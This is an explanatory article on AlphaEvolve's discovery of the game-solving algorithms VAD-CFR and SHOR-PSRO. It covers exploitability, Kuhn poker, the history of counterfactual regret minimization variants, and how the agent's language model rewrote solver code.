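# AlphaEvolve's game-solving algorithms: how they were found, how they work and how they compare with human designs

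## What was reported, and what it means to solve a game

VAD-CFR and SHOR-PSRO are two algorithms for computing strategies in games where the players cannot see everything that matters, such as poker, where each hand is private. Unlike in earlier algorithms of this kind, a language model wrote most of what is new in them. Zun Li, John Schultz, Daniel Hennes and Marc Lanctot of Google DeepMind presented both in *Discovering Multiagent Learning Algorithms with Large Language Models*, which they submitted to the preprint server arXiv on 18 February 2026. They used the company's coding agent AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) describes as a combination of language models that write programs and automated evaluators that score them.

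Each algorithm's name ends with the name of the human-designed family it extends. CFR, short for counterfactual regret minimization, runs through a game many times and shifts its strategy a little each time towards the actions that would have earned more. PSRO, short for policy-space response oracles, builds a population of strategies by repeatedly adding one that does well against the current mix.

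The first version of the paper said that VAD-CFR outperforms the best human designs and that SHOR-PSRO converges better than the standard methods of its family. The revised version, in place by May 2026, calls the two algorithms "consistently competitive" with the best human designs. It also reports that two simpler algorithms, which the researchers distilled from the evolved ones, do better on new games.

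Google DeepMind has given the work little publicity. *AlphaEvolve* (2026), its review of a year of results from the agent, came out on 7 May and covers genomics, electricity grids, chip design and several branches of mathematics. The review does not list the game-solving algorithms, although its acknowledgements include Zun Li.

### Algorithms and strategies

A player's strategy gives a probability for each available action in every situation that can come up. In a poker game, for example, a strategy might be to always bet with a king and to bluff with a jack one time in three. Each algorithm in the paper is a procedure that takes the rules of a game as input and returns strategies for the players. The same code can run on a poker game and then on a dice game because it contains nothing specific to either, whereas a strategy for the poker game is useless in the dice game.

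AlphaEvolve changed the procedure for computing strategies. Li and colleagues describe no new way to play poker or any other game. On a small poker game, VAD-CFR produces strategies that approximate the same kind of solution as those from older algorithms. The algorithms are compared by how close they get to that solution for a given amount of work.

At least one news account blurred the two. gentic.news' *Google DeepMind's Breakthrough* (2026), an article of 24 February based on a social media post, presents the result as a way to invent rules for coordinating groups of agents, with possible uses in fleets of delivery drones and autonomous vehicles. It also suggests that such algorithms might reveal "novel equilibrium concepts" in economics. An equilibrium concept is a definition of what counts as a solution to a game. VAD-CFR and SHOR-PSRO use the definition that the mathematician John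 Nash gave in 1950, and are meant to reach such a solution in fewer steps.

AlphaGo, by contrast, changed how people play. In its 2016 victory over the Go champion Lee Sedol, it played Move 37, which looked so odd that professional commentators first took it for a mistake. The move inspired experts to explore new strategies (Google DeepMind, 2026). The work of Li and colleagues contains nothing comparable.

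### Hidden cards in Kuhn poker

In an imperfect-information game, players do not know everything relevant when they act. Poker is the usual example. MIT's *In game theory, generalists sometimes win out over specialists* (2026) gives another, a bidding war over a house, in which each buyer knows their own limit but not how high the other will go. Chess does not qualify because both players see the whole board.

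In 1950 the mathematician Harold Kuhn published a poker game small enough to work out completely by hand. The deck has only a jack, a queen and a king. Each of the two players puts one chip into the pot and receives one card, and the third card stays face down. The first player either checks (passes without betting) or bets one more chip. After a bet, the second player can fold, giving up the pot, or call by matching the chip. After a check, the second player can also check, or can bet, in which case the first player must fold or call. If nobody folds, the player with the higher card takes the pot, gaining one chip if there was no bet and two if there was.

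An information set contains all the situations that the player whose turn it is cannot tell apart. For example, a first player who holds the queen cannot see whether the other player has the jack or the king. The right action may well depend on which it is, but the first player has to act the same way in both cases.

Kuhn poker has 12 information sets. There are six ways to deal two of the three cards, and each deal leads to four points where a player may have to act, which makes 24 decision points. At each point, the player to act doesn't know which of the two remaining cards the opponent holds, so the 24 points pair off into 12 information sets, six for each player. A complete strategy for one player is a list of six probabilities, each giving the chance of putting in a chip (by betting or calling) at one information set.

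### Best responses, equilibrium and exploitability

When the other players' strategies are fixed, a player has at least one best response, a strategy that earns the most against them. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one per player, in which each is a best response to the rest, so no player gains by changing strategy alone.

The idea of an equilibrium is most useful in two-player zero-sum games, where one player's winnings are the other's losses. An equilibrium strategy in such a game guarantees a player at least a certain average result, called the value of the game, whatever the opponent does. Solving the game means finding equilibrium strategies, or strategies so close to them that the difference hardly matters.

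Exploitability measures the remaining difference. Write σ for the full set of strategies, σᵢ for the strategy of player i, σ₋ᵢ for everyone else's, and uᵢ for the payoff that player i can expect. With n players,

exploitability(σ) = (1/n) × Σᵢ [ max over σᵢ′ of uᵢ(σᵢ′, σ₋ᵢ) − uᵢ(σ) ]

The bracket holds the gain that player i could make by switching to a best response while the others stay put. It is never negative, since keeping the old strategy is always an option. The average is zero exactly when every player's gain is zero, which is to say at a Nash equilibrium. (Some researchers report the sum of the gains instead. For two players that figure is twice as large, so numbers from different papers are not always comparable.)

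Rock-paper-scissors is small enough to calculate in full. Suppose a win is worth 1, a loss −1 and a tie 0, and both players choose rock 50% of the time, paper 25% and scissors 25%. Against this mix, paper wins half the time and loses a quarter of the time, so it earns 0.5 − 0.25 = 0.25. Rock earns 0.25 − 0.25 = 0, and scissors earns 0.25 − 0.5 = −0.25. Since both players use the same mix, they break even, and either would gain 0.25 by switching to paper, so the exploitability is 0.25. If both choose each option a third of the time, all three options earn zero, neither player can gain by switching, and the exploitability is zero.

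The first pair of players would have finished level over a long match, so they could not have told from the score that anything was wrong. Exploitability measures how much an opponent who knew their strategies perfectly could win against them, regardless of how those strategies score against each other.

Kuhn's solution to his poker game shows the same thing with hidden cards. The second player has a single equilibrium strategy, while the first has infinitely many, one for each value of a number α between 0 and 1/3. The table gives the probability of putting a chip in at each of the 12 information sets.

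| Card | First player, opening | First player, facing a bet after checking | Second player, after a check | Second player, after a bet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jack | α | 0 | 1/3 | 0 |
| Queen | 0 | α + 1/3 | 0 | 1/3 |
| King | 3α | 1 | 1 | 1 |

With these strategies the first player loses an average of 1/18 of a chip per hand.

The 1/3 in the jack's row is the chance that the second player bluffs. Suppose the first player has checked with a queen and now faces a bet. The second player always bets a king here and bets a jack one time in three, so three out of four such bets come from a king. Calling wins two chips a quarter of the time and loses two chips otherwise, for an average loss of one chip. Folding also loses one chip, so at this bluffing rate the first player can't profit from knowing the second player's habits.

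If the second player stops bluffing but changes nothing else, a bet after a check always means a king. A first player who checks a queen can then fold to any bet without giving up a winning hand, and wins a chip whenever the second player has the jack. This changes the first player's best result from a loss of 1/18 of a chip per hand to a gain of 1/18. If the first player was using one of the equilibrium strategies in the table, the second player's best response still earns only 1/18. In a zero-sum game the current payoffs cancel out of the formula, so the exploitability of the pair is the average of those two best results, which is 1/18 of a chip, or about 0.056.

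Exploitability can be calculated with the same formula when a game has more than two players, but a low value guarantees less. Three-player Kuhn poker, which adds a fourth card, has a known family of equilibria in which the second player can shift winnings between the other two by adjusting one parameter. The strategies remain an equilibrium, so exploitability stays at zero even when one player earns less because of another's choice.

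### Comparing algorithms by exploitability

Kuhn poker is small enough to solve by hand. For larger games, an algorithm typically starts from crude strategies, such as picking every action with equal probability, and improves them in rounds called iterations. For the main families of algorithm, researchers have proved that exploitability tends to zero in two-player zero-sum games as the number of iterations grows. Since these algorithms all approach an equilibrium eventually, researchers compare them by running each for the same number of iterations and measuring the exploitability of the resulting strategies.

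A small gap between two algorithms can take a lot of computing to close. Suppose one has reached 0.001 while the other is still at 0.01, and the slower one's value falls in proportion to 1/√T, where T is the number of iterations. To reach 0.001, the slower one will need a hundred times as many iterations as it has had so far.

Mathematical guarantees do not replace these measurements, because they bound the worst case, and two algorithms with the same guarantee can perform quite differently in practice. For example, *Virtual Double Oracle* (Papadaki, 2026), a recent paper on population-based methods, proves that exploitability within the population found so far shrinks on the order of √(k/T), under a condition on the cost of adding strategies. Here k is the size of the larger player's population and T is the number of learning rounds. The paper also compares "finite-horizon exploitability",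 the value after a limited number of rounds, in matrix games, poker and Goofspiel, a card game of simultaneous bids. A variant that gives less weight to the past could do substantially better in these games than the method with the proven bound, if the discount was well chosen.

The number of iterations is a fair measure of effort only if an iteration takes about the same amount of computation in each algorithm. The ranking can also depend on when the comparison stops, because an algorithm that leads after 100 iterations may trail after 1,000.

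The measurement itself can take a lot of computation. To find an exact best response, a program works backwards from the endings of the game. At each information set, it adds up what each action would earn across all the hidden situations in the set, weighting each situation by how likely the opponents' strategies and the deal make it, and keeps the action with the highest total. It must choose the same action for every hidden situation in the set, because the player can't tell them apart. This is quick in Kuhn poker, which has only 30 endings. In two-player Texas hold'em with a normal deck, there are about 56 trillion ways to deal the two private hands, the first three shared cards together and then the last two one at a time, without counting the different ways to bet.

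Researchers can extend this limit with great effort. In January 2015 the Computer Poker Research Group at the University of Alberta reported that its program Cepheus had essentially solved two-player limit Texas hold'em, in which the rules fix the bet sizes. A perfect opponent could win, on average, no more than 0.000986 of a big blind (the larger of the two forced opening bets) per hand. But exact exploitability figures for large games have remained scarce. *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games* (Rudolph, 2026) released what it calls the "first broadly accessible" exact exploitability computations for five large games.

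Those computations also showed why exactness is useful. In more than 7,000 training runs, neural-network methods based on CFR and on double oracle, the older idea behind PSRO, did not outperform generic policy gradient methods, which adjust a network towards actions that led to good results. Many researchers had assumed that games with hidden information needed the specialised methods.

Training a second program to beat the strategies and measuring how much it wins takes less computation than calculating exploitability exactly, but it gives only a lower bound. If the second program learns badly, a weak strategy looks strong, and an automatic search that rewards low exploitability scores could favour strategies that are just hard to learn to beat. Li and colleagues avoid this problem by using only games small enough for exact calculation. The revised version of their paper uses 18, all variants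 of poker, Goofspiel, Liar's Dice (bluffing about hidden dice), Blotto (dividing troops among battlefields) and Battleship.

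## How people designed regret-minimization algorithms

CFR dates from 2007, and researchers have been speeding it up ever since. The newest human design that Li and colleagues compared with VAD-CFR appeared at a conference in 2026, so the comparison covers nineteen years of human work. Most of these designs keep the original procedure and change a line or two.

A player's regret for a choice is how much more the player would have earned by making that choice every round. *Search in Imperfect Information Games* (2021) gives the example of always playing rock. If a player finishes ten rounds of rock-paper-scissors two points down, and ten rocks would have finished three points up against the same opposing moves, the regret for rock is 5. A regret-minimizing algorithm makes the average regret per round shrink towards zero whatever the opponents do. When two such algorithms play each other in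 a zero-sum game, their average strategies approach an equilibrium.

In a game with several decisions, "one choice" means one complete strategy, and the number of strategies grows exponentially with the number of information sets. Each player in Kuhn poker has two actions at each of six information sets, which makes 64 deterministic strategies. With 100 information sets there would be about 10³⁰. In *Regret Minimization in Games with Incomplete Information*, Zinkevich, Johanson and colleagues avoided this problem by defining a separate regret for each action at each information set. They proved that keeping all these regrets low also keeps the overall regret low.

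### One iteration of CFR

For every action at every information set, CFR stores an accumulated regret and a running total for the average strategy. Both start at zero, and in the first iteration every action has the same probability.

Each iteration begins by working out how good each action would be against the opponents' current strategies. For an action a at an information set I, the counterfactual value is

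v(I, a) = Σₕ π₋ᵢ(h) × u(h, a)

The sum runs over the situations h that make up I. The term u(h, a) is the player's expected payoff from taking action a in situation h if everyone then follows their current strategy. The weight π₋ᵢ(h) is the probability that the deal and the other players' actions lead to h. It leaves out the probabilities of the player's own earlier actions, as though the player had been trying to reach I, hence the word "counterfactual". If it included them, an algorithm that stopped visiting some part of the game would also stop learning about it.

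The value of the current strategy at I, written v(I), is the average of the action values, weighted by the probability of each action. The instantaneous regret is the difference between the two, and CFR adds it to the total:

rᵗ(I, a) = vᵗ(I, a) − vᵗ(I)

Rᵗ(I, a) = Rᵗ⁻¹(I, a) + rᵗ(I, a)

(Zinkevich and colleagues divide the total by the number of iterations. This makes no difference to the strategy, which depends only on proportions.)

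CFR then uses regret matching to get the next strategy. Each action has a probability proportional to its accumulated regret, with negative regrets counting as zero:

σᵗ⁺¹(I, a) = max(Rᵗ(I, a), 0) / Σ_b max(Rᵗ(I, b), 0)

If three actions have accumulated regrets of 3, 1 and −2, the positive regrets add up to 4, so the probabilities are 0.75, 0.25 and 0. If no action has positive regret, all actions have the same probability.

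A decision in Kuhn poker illustrates the steps. In the first iteration, both players choose every action half the time. Suppose the first player holds the queen, has checked and now faces a bet. The second player has either the jack or the king. Each deal has probability 1/6 and the second player bets half the time, so each case has weight 1/12. Folding loses one chip in both cases, which gives a counterfactual value of −1/6. Calling wins two chips against the jack and loses two against the king, for a value of 0. The current half-and-half strategy is worth −1/12, so the regret is 1/12 for calling and −1/12 for folding.

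In the second iteration the first player will therefore call every time. That is too often, because in equilibrium the probability is somewhere between 1/3 and 2/3. The second player overshoots too. With a jack, betting after a check loses half a chip on average in the first iteration and checking loses a whole one, so in the second iteration the second player always bluffs, when one time in three would be right. Strategies can go on swinging like this indefinitely, and for this reason CFR returns the average strategy:

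σ̄ᵀ(I, a) = Σₜ πᵢᵗ(I) σᵗ(I, a) / Σₜ πᵢᵗ(I)

Here πᵢᵗ(I) is the probability that the player's own actions in iteration t lead to I, so the average gives more weight to iterations in which the player was more likely to play toward I. In the example, opening with a bet also earned more than checking in the first iteration, so in the second the first player never checks a queen. The plan to call every time is therefore never used and has no weight in the average.

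### What CFR guarantees

Zinkevich and colleagues proved that player i's average overall regret after T iterations is at most

Δ × N × √A / √T

where Δ is the difference between the player's best and worst possible payoffs, N is the number of the player's information sets and A is the largest number of actions at any of them. In a two-player zero-sum game, if neither player's average regret exceeds ε, neither can gain more than 2ε by leaving the average strategies. With exploitability averaged over the players, the figure is at most ε. Since the bound tends to zero, the average strategies approach a Nash equilibrium.

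The bound is very loose. In Kuhn poker, Δ is 4, N is 6 and A is 2, so the bound is about 34/√T, and guaranteeing an exploitability of 0.01 takes about 11.5 million iterations. In practice, people usually stop after 100 to 1,000 iterations, even in far larger games, according to *Solving Imperfect-Information Games via Discounted Regret Minimization* (Brown and Sandholm, 2018).

The original experiments used two-player limit Texas hold'em, which has just under 10¹⁸ game states. Zinkevich and colleagues grouped similar hands to get a smaller game of about 1.6 × 10¹² states, a hundred times larger than anyone had solved before. They also sampled the cards at random in each iteration instead of going through every deal. After two billion iterations, which took less than 14 days on four processors, the strategy's exploitability within the smaller game was 0.0022 of a small bet per hand.

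### Three or more players

Li and colleagues use several games with more than two players. One of the four training games is three-player Kuhn poker, and the test games include four-player Kuhn poker and three-player Leduc poker. Leduc poker has two betting rounds and, in its usual two-player form, a six-card deck.

CFR still drives every player's average regret to zero in these games, because the bound on regret holds whatever the other players do. But low regret no longer implies that the average strategies are close to a Nash equilibrium, only that play as a whole approaches a coarse correlated equilibrium. *Near-Optimal Learning of Extensive-Form Games with Imperfect Information* (2022) defines this as a joint plan from which no player can gain by switching alone to another strategy. The plan may coordinate the players, for example by picking one of CFR's iterations at random and having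 everyone use their strategy from that iteration.

Averaging each player's strategies separately removes this coordination. With one opponent, this does no harm, because a fixed strategy earns the same on average against a sequence of opposing strategies as against their average. With two opponents, its earnings depend on which strategies the two used in the same iteration. If one bluffed only in iterations where the other folded, their separate averages would include hands in which both bluff, which never happened during the run.

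No known variant of CFR can be expected to find a Nash equilibrium efficiently in every game outside the two-player zero-sum class, because the problem is computationally hard in general, as *Easy as ABCs* (2024) points out. CFR sometimes gets close anyway. *Successful Nash Equilibrium Agent for a 3-Player Imperfect-Information Game* (2018) reports that it reached an approximate equilibrium in three-player Kuhn poker but did not converge to one in Leduc hold'em. Fictitious play, an older method in which each player responds to the others' average behaviour so far, may be a better choice for such games. *Fictitious Play Outperforms Counterfactual Regret Minimization* (2020) found that it gave better approximations than CFR in multiplayer games of various kinds and sizes.

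Low exploitability in a three-player game is therefore purely an experimental finding. An algorithm's exploitability may also level off above zero in such a game because its average strategies are approaching something other than an equilibrium, in which case more iterations will not help.

### CFR+ and its averaging delay

In July 2014 Tammelin (2014), in *Solving Large Imperfect Information Games Using CFR+*, introduced the first variant to make a large difference. CFR+ changes the accumulation step so that no regret can stay below zero:

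Rᵗ(I, a) = max(Rᵗ⁻¹(I, a) + rᵗ(I, a), 0)

In plain CFR, an action that did badly early on can build up a regret of, say, −100. Later gains then have to offset all 100 before regret matching selects it again, even if the opponent's strategy has changed and the action is now the best one available. In CFR+, the action comes back into use as soon as it does better than the current strategy.

CFR+ also updates the players alternately, so the second player responds to the first player's new strategy. In tests on one-card poker with decks of various sizes, CFR+'s average strategy converged more than ten times as fast as CFR's. CFR also used alternating updates in these tests, so the gain came from the other changes. CFR+ later produced Cepheus's near-perfect strategy for limit hold'em, and the program Libratus, which beat top professionals at no-limit hold'em, used CFR+ for the later stages of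 a hand.

The remaining change is to the average. Tammelin gives iteration t the weight

wᵗ = max(t − d, 0)

where d is a delay that the user sets. With d = 500, the first 500 iterations count for nothing, the 501st has weight 1 and the 1,000th has weight 500. Regrets accumulate from the start as usual. Later papers tend to describe CFR+ with weights of simply t, which is the case d = 0, and the delay drops out of view. But the original algorithm had it, and Tammelin showed its effect on a hand of no-limit Texas hold'em. VAD-CFR leaves the first 500 iterations out of its average, so the general idea was twelve years old when AlphaEvolve arrived at it.

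The best known theoretical bound for CFR+ has the same 1/√T rate as the bound for CFR but is twice as large. Researchers adopted CFR+ because it performed better in practice.

### Discounting old regret

CFR+ still gives each iteration equal weight in the accumulated regret, and Brown and Sandholm showed that this can make it converge very slowly. In their example, a single player chooses among three actions that pay 0, 1 and −1,000,000. The first iteration plays all three with equal probability, for an average payoff of −333,333. This gives the first two actions regrets of 333,333 and 333,334, so the next strategy picks each about half the time. From then on, the regrets change by less than 1 per iteration, and CFR+ takes 471,407 iterations to reach the point where it always chooses the second action.

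Linear CFR multiplies the regret from iteration t by t before adding it, and also gives that iteration weight t in the average strategy:

Rᵗ(I, a) = Rᵗ⁻¹(I, a) + t × rᵗ(I, a)

The disastrous first iteration soon has little weight, and after 970 iterations the algorithm always chooses the second action. In Brown and Sandholm's experiments, Linear CFR did best in games where a mistake could lose a player a great deal, such as hands of no-limit hold'em with a small pot and a lot of money still to bet. It did poorly in Goofspiel, where no card is a terrible choice. Adding CFR+'s floor at zero to Linear CFR produced an algorithm that did worse than either Linear CFR or CFR+ in the games they tested.

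Discounted CFR is a gentler and more flexible version. Before adding the new regret, it multiplies each old total by

- tᵅ / (tᵅ + 1) if the total is positive
- tᵝ / (tᵝ + 1) if the total is negative

It also multiplies the running total for the average strategy by (t/(t + 1))ᵞ at each iteration, which amounts to weighting iteration t by tᵞ.

Brown and Sandholm recommend α = 1.5, β = 0 and γ = 2. With α = 1.5, a positive total shrinks by half after the first iteration but by only a thousandth after the hundredth. With β = 0, the factor is always 1/2, so negative totals halve at every iteration and a bad action's total can never become very negative. With β below zero, the factor would shrink towards zero as t grows. The family includes Linear CFR, where all three exponents are 1, and CFR+ with quadratic averaging, where α is infinite, β is minus infinity and γ is 2.

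With the recommended exponents, Discounted CFR matched or beat CFR+ in every game in the study. The improvement was usually a factor of two or three in the poker games, but the two algorithms performed practically identically in Goofspiel. The best exponents differed from game to game, so Brown and Sandholm chose the recommended ones because they did consistently well. They also proved that the algorithm converges at the same 1/√T rate as CFR, with a larger constant.

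### Predicting the next regret

If the opponent's strategy changes slowly, the next regret will be similar to the last one. An algorithm can therefore count the latest regret a second time when it computes a strategy, a technique called optimism or prediction. Suppose two actions have accumulated regrets of 3 and 1, and their latest regrets were −1 and 1. Regret matching gives probabilities of 0.75 and 0.25. Counting the latest regrets again changes the totals to 2 and 2, so each action has probability 0.5. The algorithm does not add this second count to the accumulated regrets.

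Brown and Sandholm had tried this with mixed results. It helped Linear CFR in two of their four poker situations and hurt it in the other two, and it made Discounted CFR worse in all four. Farina, Kroer and Sandholm (2020), in *Faster Game Solving via Predictive Blackwell Approachability*, worked out a version with a firmer basis in theory, in which the bound on regret gets smaller as the predictions get more accurate. Predictive CFR+ accumulates regret exactly as CFR+ does, but applies regret matching to

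max(Rᵗ(I, a) + rᵗ(I, a), 0)

and weights the average by t². An iteration costs almost exactly the same as in CFR+.

Farina and colleagues compared Predictive CFR+ with CFR+, Linear CFR and Discounted CFR on 18 games. In Battleship and a pursuit game, its distance from equilibrium was 1,000 to 1,000,000 times smaller than that of the others after 500 iterations, and about ten billion times smaller after 2,000. In Goofspiel it was ahead by a factor of three to ten. In poker, it was the fastest on the tiny game of Kuhn poker, but Discounted CFR did best on Leduc poker and on the last betting round of a no-limit hold'em hand.

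The accuracy of the predictions explains much of the split. In Battleship, the predictions quickly became extremely accurate. In Goofspiel, the average error was around 10⁻⁵. In the hold'em hand, where prediction gave essentially no benefit over CFR+, it was around 10⁻³.

Alternating updates routinely make CFR+ ten to a hundred times faster, and twelve years after Tammelin's paper nobody can fully explain why. Many people have assumed that they work because the player who updates second in an iteration sees the first player's new strategy, which resembles having a perfect prediction. Li and Huang tested this in *Why Alternation Speeds Up Counterfactual Regret Minimization?* (October 2026). They compared alternating updates with a predictive method that received the same fresh information but used it for only one strategy, then discarded it. On a family of two-by-two games, the alternating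 method finished between 5 and 154 times closer to equilibrium, with a median of about 29. Their tests on 47 matrix games and three small card and dice games also counted against the other standard explanations.

### Combining prediction with discounting

Like CFR+, Predictive CFR+ weights all regrets equally, so one terrible early choice can slow it down. *Minimizing Weighted Counterfactual Regret with Optimistic Online Mirror Descent* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2024) demonstrated this by adding one bad action per player to a two-by-two game that Predictive CFR+ solves very fast. After the first iteration, the second player had a regret of 33.3 for each of the two sensible actions. At equilibrium, one of these actions should have twice the probability of the other. Because the regrets per iteration were small, the algorithm took around 1,500 iterations to reach that ratio.

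Their solution discounts the old total before adding the new regret, and discounts it again before adding the prediction:

Rᵗ = max(Rᵗ⁻¹ × (t − 1)ᵅ / ((t − 1)ᵅ + 1) + rᵗ, 0)

next strategy proportional to max(Rᵗ × tᵅ / (tᵅ + 1) + rᵗ, 0)

The average uses weights of tᵞ. A coarse search over possible values led to α = 2.3 and γ = 5, which Xu and colleagues then used for every game. In the example with the bad actions, the new algorithm had the right ratio after about 200 iterations. (Xu and colleagues call it PDCFR+, while Li and colleagues call it Discounted Predictive CFR+, or DPCFR+.)

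Over 20,000 iterations it beat the earlier variants by four to eight orders of magnitude on Goofspiel, Battleship and Liar's Dice. It again did less well on poker. On Leduc poker it was behind both Discounted CFR and CFR+ for the first 10,000 iterations. On two no-limit hold'em situations, the same algorithm without prediction did best, using exponents of 1.5 and 4 that an evolutionary search had found in 2022.

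Some of the improvement came from the t⁵ averaging rather than from discounting regret. When Xu and colleagues gave Predictive CFR+ the same averaging, it did about as well as the new algorithm in six of the twelve games. In five others the new algorithm was much faster, by five to seven orders of magnitude in the larger versions of Goofspiel and Liar's Dice. The convergence proof doesn't cover the exponents 2.3 and 5, because it requires the weights on regret to favour recent iterations at least as strongly as the weights on the average do. Xu and colleagues used those exponents because they worked well in practice.

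### Hyperparameter schedules

All the exponents so far stay the same throughout a run. Zhang, McAleer and Sandholm (2024), in *Faster Game Solving via Hyperparameter Schedules*, let them change with time. Their paper first came out in 2024 and appeared at the AAAI conference in 2026. An earlier method had trained a neural network to adjust the exponents of Discounted CFR, which took 24 hours on 200 processor cores. Zhang and colleagues replaced the network with straight lines:

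α = 1 + 3t/n

β = −1 − 2t/n

γ = 30 − 5t/n

n is the total number of iterations, which the user must fix in advance. A milder version starts γ at 15 and ends it at 10. Discounted CFR can use all three schedules. Predictive CFR+ needs only the one for γ. The resulting algorithm is called HS-PCFR+(30), or HS-PCFR+(15) for the milder version.

An averaging exponent of 30 is much larger than the 2 used in earlier algorithms. In a run of 1,000 iterations, iteration 500 has a quarter of the last iteration's weight with γ = 2, but only about one hundred-millionth under the new schedule. The first half of the run therefore contributes almost nothing to the average. This is close to the effect of Tammelin's delay with d = 500, except that the weights rise smoothly.

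Zhang and colleagues compared HS-PCFR+(30) with the best of four earlier algorithms on ten games, after 1,000 iterations. Its exploitability was on average 12.5 orders of magnitude lower. That average depends heavily on games such as Battleship and a small version of Liar's Dice, where exploitability was still falling exponentially when the run ended. On six-sided Liar's Dice, Leduc poker and a larger version of Leduc poker, the scheduled version of Discounted CFR was more than ten times better than HS-PCFR+(30). They recommend the scheduled version of Discounted CFR for large poker games.

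Much of this precision is useless to someone who wants a strategy to play with. Dividing the exploitability of Cepheus by a trillion, for example, would make no practical difference in play. But the large factors do show that the algorithm reaches any given level of exploitability sooner. Raising γ from 2 to 30 makes the algorithm much faster, but it also makes the mathematical guarantee about ten times weaker, because the bound is proportional to one plus the largest value of γ.

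The gains from different papers can't simply be multiplied together, because the experiments used different games and often ran for different lengths. Brown and Sandholm ran their poker experiments for 32,768 iterations, Xu and colleagues ran theirs for 20,000, and Zhang and colleagues mostly ran theirs for 1,000. Li and colleagues stopped at 1,000, which suits an algorithm whose schedule was designed for that length.

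### Three choices in every variant

Each of these algorithms specifies how to accumulate regret, how to turn the accumulated regret into a strategy, and how much weight each iteration gets in the average. The table lists these rules for the human designs, with the recommended exponents where there are any. "Positive part" means negative values count as zero.

| Algorithm | Accumulating regret | Next strategy proportional to | Weight of iteration t in the average |
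|---|---|---|---|
| CFR (2007) | Add rᵗ | Positive part of Rᵗ | 1 |
| CFR+ (2014) | Add rᵗ, then raise negative totals to 0 | Rᵗ | max(t − d, 0) |
| Linear CFR (2018) | Add t × rᵗ | Positive part of Rᵗ | t |
| Discounted CFR (2018) | Discount positive totals with α = 1.5, halve negative ones, add rᵗ | Positive part of Rᵗ | t² |
| Predictive CFR+ (2020) | As in CFR+ | Positive part of Rᵗ + rᵗ | t² |
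| Discounted Predictive CFR+ (2024) | Discount with α = 2.3, add rᵗ, then raise negative totals to 0 | Positive part of discounted Rᵗ + rᵗ | t⁵ |
| HS-PCFR+(30) (2024) | As in CFR+ | As in Predictive CFR+ | Exponent falls from 30 to 25 during the run |

Li and colleagues built their search around the same three choices. They split the code of CFR+ into three Python classes, one for each choice, and had AlphaEvolve rewrite all three.

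## How AlphaEvolve rewrites and scores algorithm code

Turning CFR+ into one of its successors takes only a few lines of code. AlphaEvolve automates the search for such changes. A language model proposes edits, an automatic test measures the exploitability of the resulting strategies, and programs that score well become starting points for further edits.

### One round of the search

AlphaEvolve keeps a population of programs, which at first contains only the one that its users supply, known as the seed. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025), which applies the agent to mathematics, compares the process to natural selection. The language model supplies the variation, and the scores play the part of fitness. A round has five steps:

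1. AlphaEvolve picks one program as the parent, favouring high scores, and picks some other good programs as examples.
2. It puts the parent, the examples and a set of instructions into a prompt.
3. The language model replies with edits to the parent's code.
4. AlphaEvolve applies the edits and runs the new program on the test problems to get its scores.
5. If the program works, it joins the population along with its scores.

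The parent stays in the population, so a bad edit wastes only the time it takes to test. AlphaEvolve can shorten that time by running each new program on easy problems first and dropping it if it does badly. It also runs many rounds at once. Good programs can come from long chains of edits, such as the 15 successive changes that produced one of its programs for matrix multiplication.

If AlphaEvolve always edited the best program, the population would soon fill with near-copies, and the search would stall if that program could not be improved further. According to Google DeepMind, AlphaEvolve's database draws on two older methods of keeping variety. MAP-Elites sorts candidates by their characteristics and keeps the best of each kind, even if it is far from the best overall. The island model evolves several groups mostly apart from one another.

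People were evolving programs long before language models, but they had to hand-write the rules for altering them. A language model can make the kind of change a programmer would make and can use what it has learned about the subject. AlphaEvolve's model had probably learned a good deal about CFR. The first version of the paper by Li and colleagues includes the code of another CFR variant, from an early trial of the search. A comment in that code describes its averaging rule as "like DCFR/PDCFR+", meaning Discounted CFR and the algorithm that Xu and colleagues published in 2024. The published prompt names neither, so the model most likely learned about them from its training data. The code may have started from CFR+, which dates from 2014, but the model could draw on work published ten years later.

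Google DeepMind measured how much the evolutionary part contributes by switching it off, so that the model received the original program every time. It tested this on two mathematical problems, multiplying matrices in fewer steps and arranging spheres around a central sphere. The full system did clearly better on both. Removing the background information from the prompt also worsened results on both problems, and using only a small language model worsened them on the matrix problem. Li and colleagues report no such comparison for games, so their work doesn't show how far the model would have got by repeatedly trying to improve CFR+ without a population.

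### The code that the model could edit

In the game experiments, Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrote only three classes of the solver. People had already written the rest, which goes through the game tree, works out the regrets and calls the three classes at each information set. The table shows what each class does and how it starts out in CFR+, the algorithm this search started from.

| Class | Main inputs | Output | Rule in CFR+ |
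|---|---|---|---|
| RegretAccumulator | Latest regrets, old totals, iteration number | New accumulated regrets | Add the latest regrets, then raise negative totals to 0 |
| PolicyFromRegretAccumulator | Latest regrets, accumulated regrets, iteration number, previous strategy | Next strategy | Regret matching |
| PolicyAccumulator | Current strategy, latest regrets, iteration number, probability of reaching the information set | New running total for the average strategy | Give iteration t a weight of t |

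A class can contain any Python code, as long as it accepts these inputs and returns the right kind of output. It can also store its own variables between calls. This gives the model much more freedom than a search over exponents would. The model can add a new quantity, make one rule depend on another or replace a formula with a set of conditions.

The model could not change how the solver goes through the tree or the order in which players update. Alternating updates speed up CFR+ in practice, but any such gain had to come from the people who wrote the solver.

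Li and colleagues describe the three classes as broad enough to express every known variant of CFR. The classes can express the variants in their comparison, but not those that deal the cards at random instead of going through every deal, because the dealing happens outside the classes. They can express the scheduled algorithms of Zhang and colleagues only if the program hard-codes the total number of iterations, because the exponents depend on that number and the classes do not receive it.

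The search for a PSRO algorithm used two classes. TrainMetaStrategySolver chooses the mix of strategies to which PSRO computes its next best response, and EvalMetaStrategySolver chooses the mix whose exploitability determines the score. Both started with the uniform rule, which gives every strategy in the population the same weight. The solver around them computes best responses and payoffs exactly. A program can therefore improve its score by building a better population or by choosing a better mix from the same one.

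### The prompt

In the main text, Li and colleagues shorten the prompt to one sentence that asks for changes to lower exploitability. In the full prompt, which is in the appendix, they ask the model to act as an expert in game theory, learning and optimization, and to aim for faster convergence to strategies with low exploitability. They then explain how the solver stores the accumulated regrets and the average strategy, and list the three parts of CFR that the model may change. Earlier programs that did well come next, followed by the program to improve.

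The PSRO prompt is similar but adds a short explanation of the method and describes ready-made functions that the model's code can call. For example, these functions can compute a best response in the full game or the exact payoffs of a set of strategies.

The model must reply with a list of edits. Each one quotes up to four consecutive lines of the current code and gives their replacement. The quoted lines must match the existing code character for character, including comments. If the same lines occur in several places, the edit changes all of them. A large change takes several small edits, which must be consistent. For example, if one edit introduces a new parameter, another must define it.

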